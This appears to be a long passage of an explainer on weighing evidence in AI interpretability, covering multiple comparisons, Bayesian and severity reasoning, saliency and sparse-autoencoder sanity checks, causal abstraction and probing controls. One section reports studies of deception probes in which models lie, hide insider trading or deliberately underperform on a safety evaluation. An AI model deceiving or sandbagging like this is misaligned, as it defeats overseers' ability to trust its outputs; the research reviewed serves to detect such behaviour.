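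We can reach the same conclusion from the prior. Suppose exactly one of the 144 heads has the effect and the test detects it 80% of the time. Each head starts with a 1 in 144 chance of being the right one. A positive result is 16 times as likely for the right head as for any other (0.8 / 0.05), which raises that chance to only about 10%. Counting heads gives the same figure, since testing them all yields an average of 0.8 true positives and 7.15 false ones.

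*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, a brain-imaging study from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and "asked" it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests.

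One remedy is to lower the threshold to 0.035% per head (5% divided by 144), which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Another is to use fresh sentences to retest the heads that passed, which on average leaves 0.36 of the 7.2 false positives. But fresh sentences from the same templates don't remove errors that both tests share.

Many searches also go unreported. A researcher who tries 12 layers, five datasets and three ways of scoring the result has run 180 analyses, and should expect nine of them to be significant at the 5% level by chance. One who stops at the first combination that gives a clear picture may not think of this as a search. To weigh a result, readers need to know how many combinations the researcher tried.

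### Surprising effects in other sciences

John Ioannidis made low priors and biased analysis the centre of a 2005 paper, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He calculated the share of positive findings that are true from four quantities: the odds R that a tested relationship is real, the power of the study (its chance of detecting a real effect), the significance threshold α, and a bias u. The bias is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers nevertheless report as positive. His formula can be written as:

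odds that a positive finding is true = R × (power + u × (1 − power)) / (α + u × (1 − α))

For a single experiment, the bias u plays the same role as r, the chance of a flaw, in the shared-error model. With even prior odds, 80% power and a bias of 0.1, 85% of positive findings are true. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the same power and a bias of 0.3, 20% are true. Ioannidis calculated these percentages from a model, using priors and biases he chose himself, so they don't measure how often real findings are false.

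In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of several hundred psychologists, repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. They used large samples and, where possible, the original materials. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one, and the average effect was about half as large. Effects that raters judged more surprising replicated less often, with a correlation of about −0.24 between surprise and replication.

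That correlation is modest, and it doesn't isolate surprise as the cause, since surprising studies may also have had weaker evidence to begin with. Brent Wilson and John Wixted examined a related pattern in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology* (2018). About half of the project's cognitive psychology studies had replicated, but only a quarter of its social psychology studies had. Wilson and Wixted estimated from the same data that social psychologists had been testing effects with lower prior odds, which might explain the gap. They don't regard testing less likely effects as a defect. A field that values risky ideas will have more failures, and it needs stricter thresholds or more powerful experiments to match the replication rate of a cautious field.

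These rates don't transfer directly to interpretability, because a psychologist's sample is often small and costly to enlarge, whereas an interpretability researcher can usually run thousands more sentences. But the dependence on prior odds still applies, because it follows from Bayes' rule.

### Refuting a claim

A single observation can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that GPT-2 small always fails the IOI task without its Name Movers. A thousand failures would support this claim without proving it, but it is false if the model succeeds on even one sentence. In Bayesian terms, a success has probability zero under the claim, so observing one lowers the claim's probability to zero whatever the prior was.

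The refutation works only if the experiment did what the researcher thinks it did. Her code must have removed the right heads, the average she put in their place must not have leaked the answer, and her score must measure success at the task. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis in isolation. It can only show that at least one of the assumptions behind the failed prediction is wrong. For example, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. This contradicted the theory that light consists of particles, but only together with further assumptions about how water acts on those particles.

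Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a claim and 95% confident in the experimental setup. If the setup works, the result will be negative exactly when the claim is false. If it doesn't work, a negative result has a 50% chance whether or not the claim is true. After a negative result, her confidence in the claim drops to 19%. If she had been only 70% confident in the setup, the same result would lower her confidence in the claim only to 61%. The setup would be 68% likely to have failed, so she would be right to suspect the experiment first.

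Whether one counterexample is decisive depends on checks that researchers can make beforehand. For example, they can run the same ablation code on components whose removal is known to break the task. If the model still succeeds, the code or the score is faulty.

### Severe tests

Not everyone accepts that the weight of evidence depends on prior probabilities. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, the philosopher Deborah Mayo asks instead how severely an experiment has tested a claim. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well if the claim were false. On this view, a result is no evidence for a claim if it would have looked favourable even if the claim were false.

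The search through 144 heads is a test of almost no severity for the claim that one of them has the effect. If none of them has it, the chance that the search would find nothing is less than 0.1%. Possible flaws also reduce severity. A test with a 5% false-positive rate has a severity of 95% if it is sound, but a 20% chance of a flaw that makes every result positive reduces the chance of exposing a false claim to 76%.

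Mayo and the Bayesians mostly agree on these matters, because both want the favourable result to be improbable if the claim is false. They disagree about the claim that starts with a probability of 1%. If it passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, it can do so with a severity of 95%, while a Bayesian would give it a probability of only 17%. Colin Howson and other Bayesian critics say that judging this claim by severity ignores the base rate and leads people to accept claims that are probably false. Mayo replies that severity measures how well this experiment has tested this claim, not how probable the claim is, and that the share of other claims in the field that turn out to be true doesn't affect it.

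Judging an interpretability study by severity requires no prior, which is useful because two readers may never agree on one. But like the likelihood ratio, severity requires an estimate of how the test behaves when the claim is false.

### The case for a single striking finding

Olah and Jermyn make the best case for trusting some findings that have been neither replicated nor tested statistically. Robert Hooke didn't need error bars when he drew the cells he saw through a microscope. A faulty lens can blur or distort an image, but neither it nor random noise can produce rows of tiny compartments. They call this the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measurement, which must therefore reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what.

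Olah and Jermyn give two examples from neural networks. DeepDream, a technique that alters an image to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, fills ordinary photographs with elaborate, repeating forms. InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. When researchers plotted the weights that connect these neurons, they saw an orderly pattern. Olah and Jermyn grant that people could argue about what the pattern means, but think it is far too detailed to be chance.

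They also claim that cherry-picking doesn't invalidate such findings. Hooke's drawing would show something real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. The arithmetic supports this claim. If a pattern had a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising from noise, a researcher who looked in a million places would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding one by accident. But if the chance were 5%, a researcher who took just twenty independent looks would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one by accident.

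They are motivated partly by distrust of metrics. They argue that a researcher can measure a number carefully without knowing whether it tracks the property she cares about. In their own group's work on dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, summary statistics made one variant look promising, and the team realised that the statistics were misleading only when it inspected individual features. They also recognise that people easily fool themselves with qualitative results.

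The argument holds only if the structure does not come from another source. However complex a pattern is, its complexity rules out only noise. The structure could still have been in the input already, or the method could have put it there, and in either case the pattern could be nearly certain to appear even if the claim about the network is false. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Some of these look highly structured, but mostly because they reproduce the structure of the original image.

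Researchers can check the condition directly by applying the same method to an untrained network. The evidence from the weights between curve detectors should hold up under this test, because a researcher reads those weights straight from the network, without an input image, and random weights would not show the same order. DeepDream is a less clear case because it starts from a photograph, and the network's architecture may also contribute to the result.

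### Saliency maps and edge detectors

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this check for saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The simplest method computes the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others modify the gradient, multiply it by the image, or average it over many versions of the image.

The team took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, block by block from output to input. After each step it recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change. Gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network,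 stayed the same even when no learned weights were left.

Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had lost their weights. But the signs in the maps, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. Someone judging the maps by eye could have missed this change.

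In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new images, because they have learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which finds sharp boundaries in an image without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

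In these cases the structure in the maps came from the photograph. The maps that failed the tests can't help with tasks that depend on what the network has learned, such as finding its mistakes. But Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a first check on new methods rather than a judgment of existing ones.

Later work found that the result depends on details of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it examined that leaves the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights, but that the result depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more serious objection. If a photograph contains one object, the object's outline and the region that matters to the network are nearly the same, so even a good map might look like the output of an edge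 detector. Its experiments therefore used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

The failure in the original test may be due partly to an assumption about the images, and not only to a flaw in the method. This is an example of Duhem's problem. The original result still shows that a plausible-looking map of a single-object photograph is little evidence about the network, but not that Guided Backpropagation is useless on every image.

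### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. To see whether those features mean anything, researchers often have a language model describe each one based on the text that activates it. A feature's auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can use that description to tell where the feature is active.

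In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output, and in others they randomised everything. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

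In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower. This may explain why an earlier study of one-layer transformers, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in 2023, found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones.

The structure probably comes from the text. Language is already sparse because particular words and topics occur rarely, and a random network may preserve that sparsity or even strengthen it. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities in small artificial examples but didn't settle which matters more. Even an untrained network can have an easily described feature, such as one that responds only to the word "river".

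The team did find a difference in which tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In the random models, features in later layers still responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that a network has learned the features, but because of this difference they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. They say researchers should routinely compare against random networks.

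Two later papers randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. When researchers used the five best features to detect a concept, these partly random autoencoders did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model on six benchmarks. On three of them, including auto-interpretability, shuffling the directions that the features write back into the model made no detectable difference, because those benchmarks never use them. A fully random autoencoder with the same number of active features did clearly worse on all six, although its score of 0.74 on one concept-detection benchmark could be mistaken for a weak success.

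Comparing a trained autoencoder with a random one is a weaker test than the comparison Heap and colleagues made. If the trained autoencoder does better, its training captured some structure in the activations. But that structure could have come from the text, so the language model may not have had to learn it.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Interventions might seem safer, since the researcher changes the network and watches the output. Causal abstraction uses them to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied it to the IOI task with a very simple algorithm that has a single internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. The test works as follows:

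1. Take two sentences, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its variable with the value from the source, and note which name it outputs.
2. Run the network on both sentences and save the activations at one layer.
3. Transform these activations with an "alignment map", a reversible function that is supposed to put the variable in a known place. Copy that part from the source to the base, reverse the transformation, and let the network finish.
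4. Count how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's. This is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

The researcher doesn't know the right map beforehand, so she trains one to maximize accuracy and then tests it on new pairs. Most studies allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it.

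They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map with perfect accuracy then exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then compute the answer from the input information and choose an activation that produces it, so the map is in effect doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

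The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the team also tried to train one. With the most flexible maps, a small network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy on a task of judging whether pairs of objects match. On IOI, Pythia models with random weights reached 100%, although they can't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to perfect only when the model had finished training. By the standard of severity, reaching 100% accuracy with an unrestricted map is almost no test, because a network that has learned nothing can do it too.

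These maps failed one test, in which Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. Accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised facts about particular names. They infer that generalisation to new inputs should be central to such studies. They don't offer a general rule for how flexible a map may be, but they suggest restricting it to linear functions if there is good reason to think that the network stores the information linearly. Otherwise the researcher has to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

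Defenders of causal abstraction reply that it was never meant to work with arbitrary maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines implementation relative to a suitable class of transformations, and notes that a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm in a network trained on the matching task. It also says there was no known case of a pretrained large language model representing such a variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues disagree, citing several studies as strong support for non-linear encoding.

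*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can itself supply the structure it seems to find in a model. For example, a language model might choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose a neuron is added that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to anything later in the network. A linear map can link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" through the map then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb, although no part of the model does.

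The team found features of this kind in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The team concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network. Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the most extreme cases, but a researcher who finds high accuracy still has to show that the link between what the feature detects and what it controls comes from the network rather than the map.

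## Weighing a probing result

A researcher has to fit a probe to a network's activations, so the structure it finds may come from the fitting, as with a flexible alignment map. Suppose a probe on one layer of a language model correctly labels the part of speech of 97% of the words in new sentences. The probe could score this high even if the model hasn't learned any grammar, or has learned some but doesn't use it. The table lists the checks the researcher can run, starting with those that take the least work.

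| Check | What she does | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Fits the same probe to randomised networks | The score doesn't depend on anything the network learned |
| Control task | Fits the probe to random labels | The probe can learn any labels by rote |
| Description length | Measures how much data or how large a probe the score requires | The probe reaches the score only with great effort |
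| New dataset | Tests the probe on text of another kind | The probe relies on a quirk of its training data |
| Intervention | Removes or changes the direction the probe found | The information is present but the model doesn't use it |

### Null models

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and looked in its activations for signs of whether each review was positive or negative. Some components of the activations correlated with the answer at the 5% level, and a simple probe did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but it doesn't help when a probe beats guessing by a wide margin.

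A random network can support a good probe because it preserves much of its input. The word "terrible" still produces its own pattern of activations, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that this pattern goes with negative ones. Comparing the probe with guessing therefore sets too low a standard, as it did for sparse autoencoders on random networks. Méloux and colleagues propose a comparison with random networks instead:

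1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score, such as its accuracy on sentences it hasn't seen.
2. Create B null models, for instance copies of the network with fresh random weights.
3. Repeat the whole procedure on each null model, including the training of a new probe, and record the score.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the trained network's score, and compute the p-value.

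p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of B + 1 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of ranking first would be 1 in B + 1.

With 20 null models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network passes at the 5% level only if it scores higher than all 20, since a single null model that matches it raises the p-value to 0.095. Testing each layer separately requires many more null models. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and dividing 5% by 12 gives a threshold of about 0.4%, which no layer can reach with fewer than 239 null models. A researcher can avoid this correction by scoring each network, trained or random, by its best layer, so that the whole search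 counts as one test.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three claims. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe on every layer. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 20 random reinitialisations of BERT. For parts of speech, which they tested on 500 sentences, only the middle layers passed, and the effects were much smaller than a comparison with guessing had suggested. Raising the number of null models to 100 changed neither result.

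The sentiment result greatly reduces the value of the original observation. Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to the claim that training taught BERT to represent sentiment. If the claim is true, probes would almost certainly beat guessing at all 12 layers. If it is false, the chance is still perhaps 95%, because probes on random networks beat guessing too. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, which raises her confidence to 21%. The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, however. The gap between trained and random networks grew towards the later layers, and a different probe or more data might have made it clearer.

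The results from the twelve layers aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence, because each layer builds on the one below and all of them can carry information about the review's words. Testing more collections of film reviews would add little for the same reason.

The third claim was that language models learn a map of the world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had supported it with probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. Méloux and colleagues repeated this on Pythia-160m, but their null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks above them. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe accounts for.

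The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so much of the map is available before the network processes anything. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did only slightly better than random ones, but the random networks' scores varied so little that the trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above them. The probe supports the claim that the later layers add something to the map, but not that they build most of it.

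The right null model depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising all the weights except the embeddings tests whether the later layers contributed. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the probe beats chance. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomly rotating the activations, but an ordinary linear probe would do as well after a rotation, so that null is better suited to claims about individual neurons. They call removing dead salmons a "low bar", since a probe can easily beat a random network and still mislead.

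### Control tasks

If a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this learning a probe can do by itself. They drew a random part-of-speech tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that every "dog" might become a preposition and every "ran" an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then compared the two accuracies:

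selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers rather than attention. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
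| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Dropout, which researchers often used to keep probes simple, slightly lowered this probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

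Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this to work out the tag.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but the layer under study may have contributed little. Hewitt and Liang also placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. Word embeddings already group nouns with nouns, but they have no such pattern for the control task's random tags. A researcher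 who wants to credit a particular layer therefore needs a null model, such as this untrained network, as well as a control task.

Critics have also questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it is too unlike language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task a word always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible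 for success on random labels.

These objections are good reasons not to treat any particular selectivity as a pass mark. A control task is most informative when the researcher designs it around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer. Patching works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early an activation came.

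The paper uses two controls. One gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so only position remains informative. The paper scores the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful case above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their success.

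### Description length

Selectivity changes with the size of the probe and the amount of training data, and the researcher has to choose both. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead use a score that accounts for how hard the task is for the probe to learn. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

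If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag costs −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and 5.5 bits when the probe is guessing blindly among 45 tags. But they don't have a trained probe at the start, so they have to build one as they go:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags.
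2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%.
4. They retrain and continue, roughly doubling the total each time, until Bob has every tag.

The number of bits sent is the description length. With t₁ for the size of the first block, it is:

description length = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct tag)

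The sum covers all the later tags, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. If the activations follow a simple rule, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining tags add little to the total. If the probe has to memorise word by word, its predictions stay poor for longer and the total grows. Voita and Titov call this the online code. They also use a variational code, which directly counts the information in the probe's weights.

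They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell in the table gives the figure for real tags, then the figure for random tags. The description lengths come from the online code. Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Description length in kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
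| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, so accuracy is useless for telling the two apart. But the description length, measured in bits, was nearly twice as long for the random tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also ranked the other layers more consistently. Which of the first two layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their description lengths stayed well apart.

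Description length also helps distinguish a trained model from a null model when accuracies are close. In a second experiment, part-of-speech probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the embeddings. The description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, compared with 462 for the embeddings alone. Even random layers make the tags easier to learn, probably because they mix in information from neighbouring words, but trained layers help much more.

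The two codes usually agree, but they disagreed on one task, which was to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On the second layer, the online code was shorter for the trained network than for the random one (55 versus 65 kilobits), while the variational code was slightly longer (56.8 versus 54.3). When the difference is this small, a researcher should compute both codes before claiming that training helped.

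### A new dataset

A probe can pass all these checks by relying on a pattern that exists only in one dataset. This is a particular danger when researchers look for truth or deception, because they usually train the probe on simple examples and hope it will work on complicated ones.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and it learns to separate the true ones from the false ones. The activations might carry information about truth, or only about which words often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". Both explanations predict high accuracy on new cities, but they predict different results on negated statements. "Paris is not in France" is false even though "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a probe should classify it correctly if it detects truth and incorrectly if it detects word association.

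A single test on negated statements can therefore be stronger evidence than any number of tests on new cities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the probe detects truth. If it does, she gives it a 50% chance of high accuracy on negated statements, since a real signal might still transfer poorly. If it doesn't, she gives it a 2% chance. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises her confidence to 86%. A failure has a ratio of about 0.51 and lowers it to 11%.

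Early truth probes did badly when tested on new kinds of text. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two prominent methods and found that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways, including to negated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got better transfer by training on statements together with their negations. This improves the probe, but negation can then no longer be used to test it on a new kind of text. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes for errors in a model's answers often didn't carry over from one dataset to another, and concluded that language models have no single, universal encoding of truthfulness.

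In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in realistic settings where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

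The probe separated honest from deceptive responses in these tests with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Because the tests were so different from the training data, these results are much better evidence than the same accuracy on more instructed lies would have been. They still consider the probes too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

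The probe may still be responding to text that sounds deceptive, rather than to anything the model keeps hidden. The 1% false-positive rate doesn't rule this out, because ordinary chat seldom sounds deceptive. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) tested this explanation by comparing a monitor that sees only the text with one that also sees the probe's output. The probes improved detection only weakly.

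*Liars' Bench* (2025) provides a harder test, with 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models in seven datasets. The datasets vary both the model's reason for lying and the kind of belief it lies about. The paper tests three detection techniques, some of which use the model's activations and some only its text. They systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially when it's impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the model lied.

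These are the cases where a probe for hidden deception would be most useful. Together, the results support the claim that a linear probe can recognise several kinds of deceptive response, including kinds absent from its training data. They give much less support to the claim that it has found a general signal of the intention to deceive. A failure on one kind of lie counts more against the probe than against the existence of such a signal, because it could also mean that the training examples were too narrow.

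### Changing what the probe found

A probe can read a real property on every kind of text even though the model never uses that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task where the property couldn't help. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so a network could learn nothing about the answer from tense.

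They trained recurrent networks on these pairs, then used a probe to read tense from the networks' representations of new sentences. For one version of the network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same version was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe was 82.9% accurate. The probe could therefore read tense almost equally well whether or not the task required it.

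Most of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a related comparison on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the network started with random embeddings. But Ravichander and colleagues found that networks that learn their embeddings from scratch can still encode properties they don't need, and in artificial data they can do so even when the property is random noise.

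Researchers who can't retrain the model can intervene on its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at its own task. It trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new linear probe does no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, it deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion could harm the model.

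They did this to BERT's final layer, just before the model predicts words. BERT initially predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |
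| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage done by removing the information it decodes. Their probe for the start of a phrase did 26 percentage points better than always guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not harm the model. The probe for named entities beat the same baseline by only 7 points, yet removal lowered the model's accuracy by 11 points. The study covers only six properties, so it is weak evidence about probes in general, but the phrase-start result is enough to refute the claim that a model must use whatever a probe can decode.

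The table can't be interpreted without the random control. BERT's final layer has 768 dimensions, and removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of them. Removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing, so the low score for grammatical relations is little evidence of their importance. The evidence is much stronger for the 12 part-of-speech classes, because removing their directions did far more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

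Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that deleting the relations had also removed other information.

The result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words BERT had to predict hidden from it, as they are during training. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2% when they deleted the information about phrase ends, and to 57.3% when they deleted the same number of random directions instead. This small difference suggests that BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it can't see the word. A property that seems unused in one setting may therefore matter in another.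 The model may also have used the property in an earlier layer, or may use a non-linear trace of it that the deletion left behind.

A researcher can also push the activations along a direction, rather than deleting it, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Marks and Tegmark did this with their truth directions and could make a model treat false statements as true and vice versa. They also compared directions from different kinds of probe. One kind, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, classified statements about as well as more elaborate probes, but its directions had more effect on the model's answers. Two probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how closely they match what the model uses.

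Joshi and colleagues point to cases of the opposite outcome, where a probe is highly accurate but steering along its direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Even when steering works, for example by making a model refuse more requests, the result covers only the prompts the researcher tested and may not extend to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

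## Weighing a circuit that is found again in the same model

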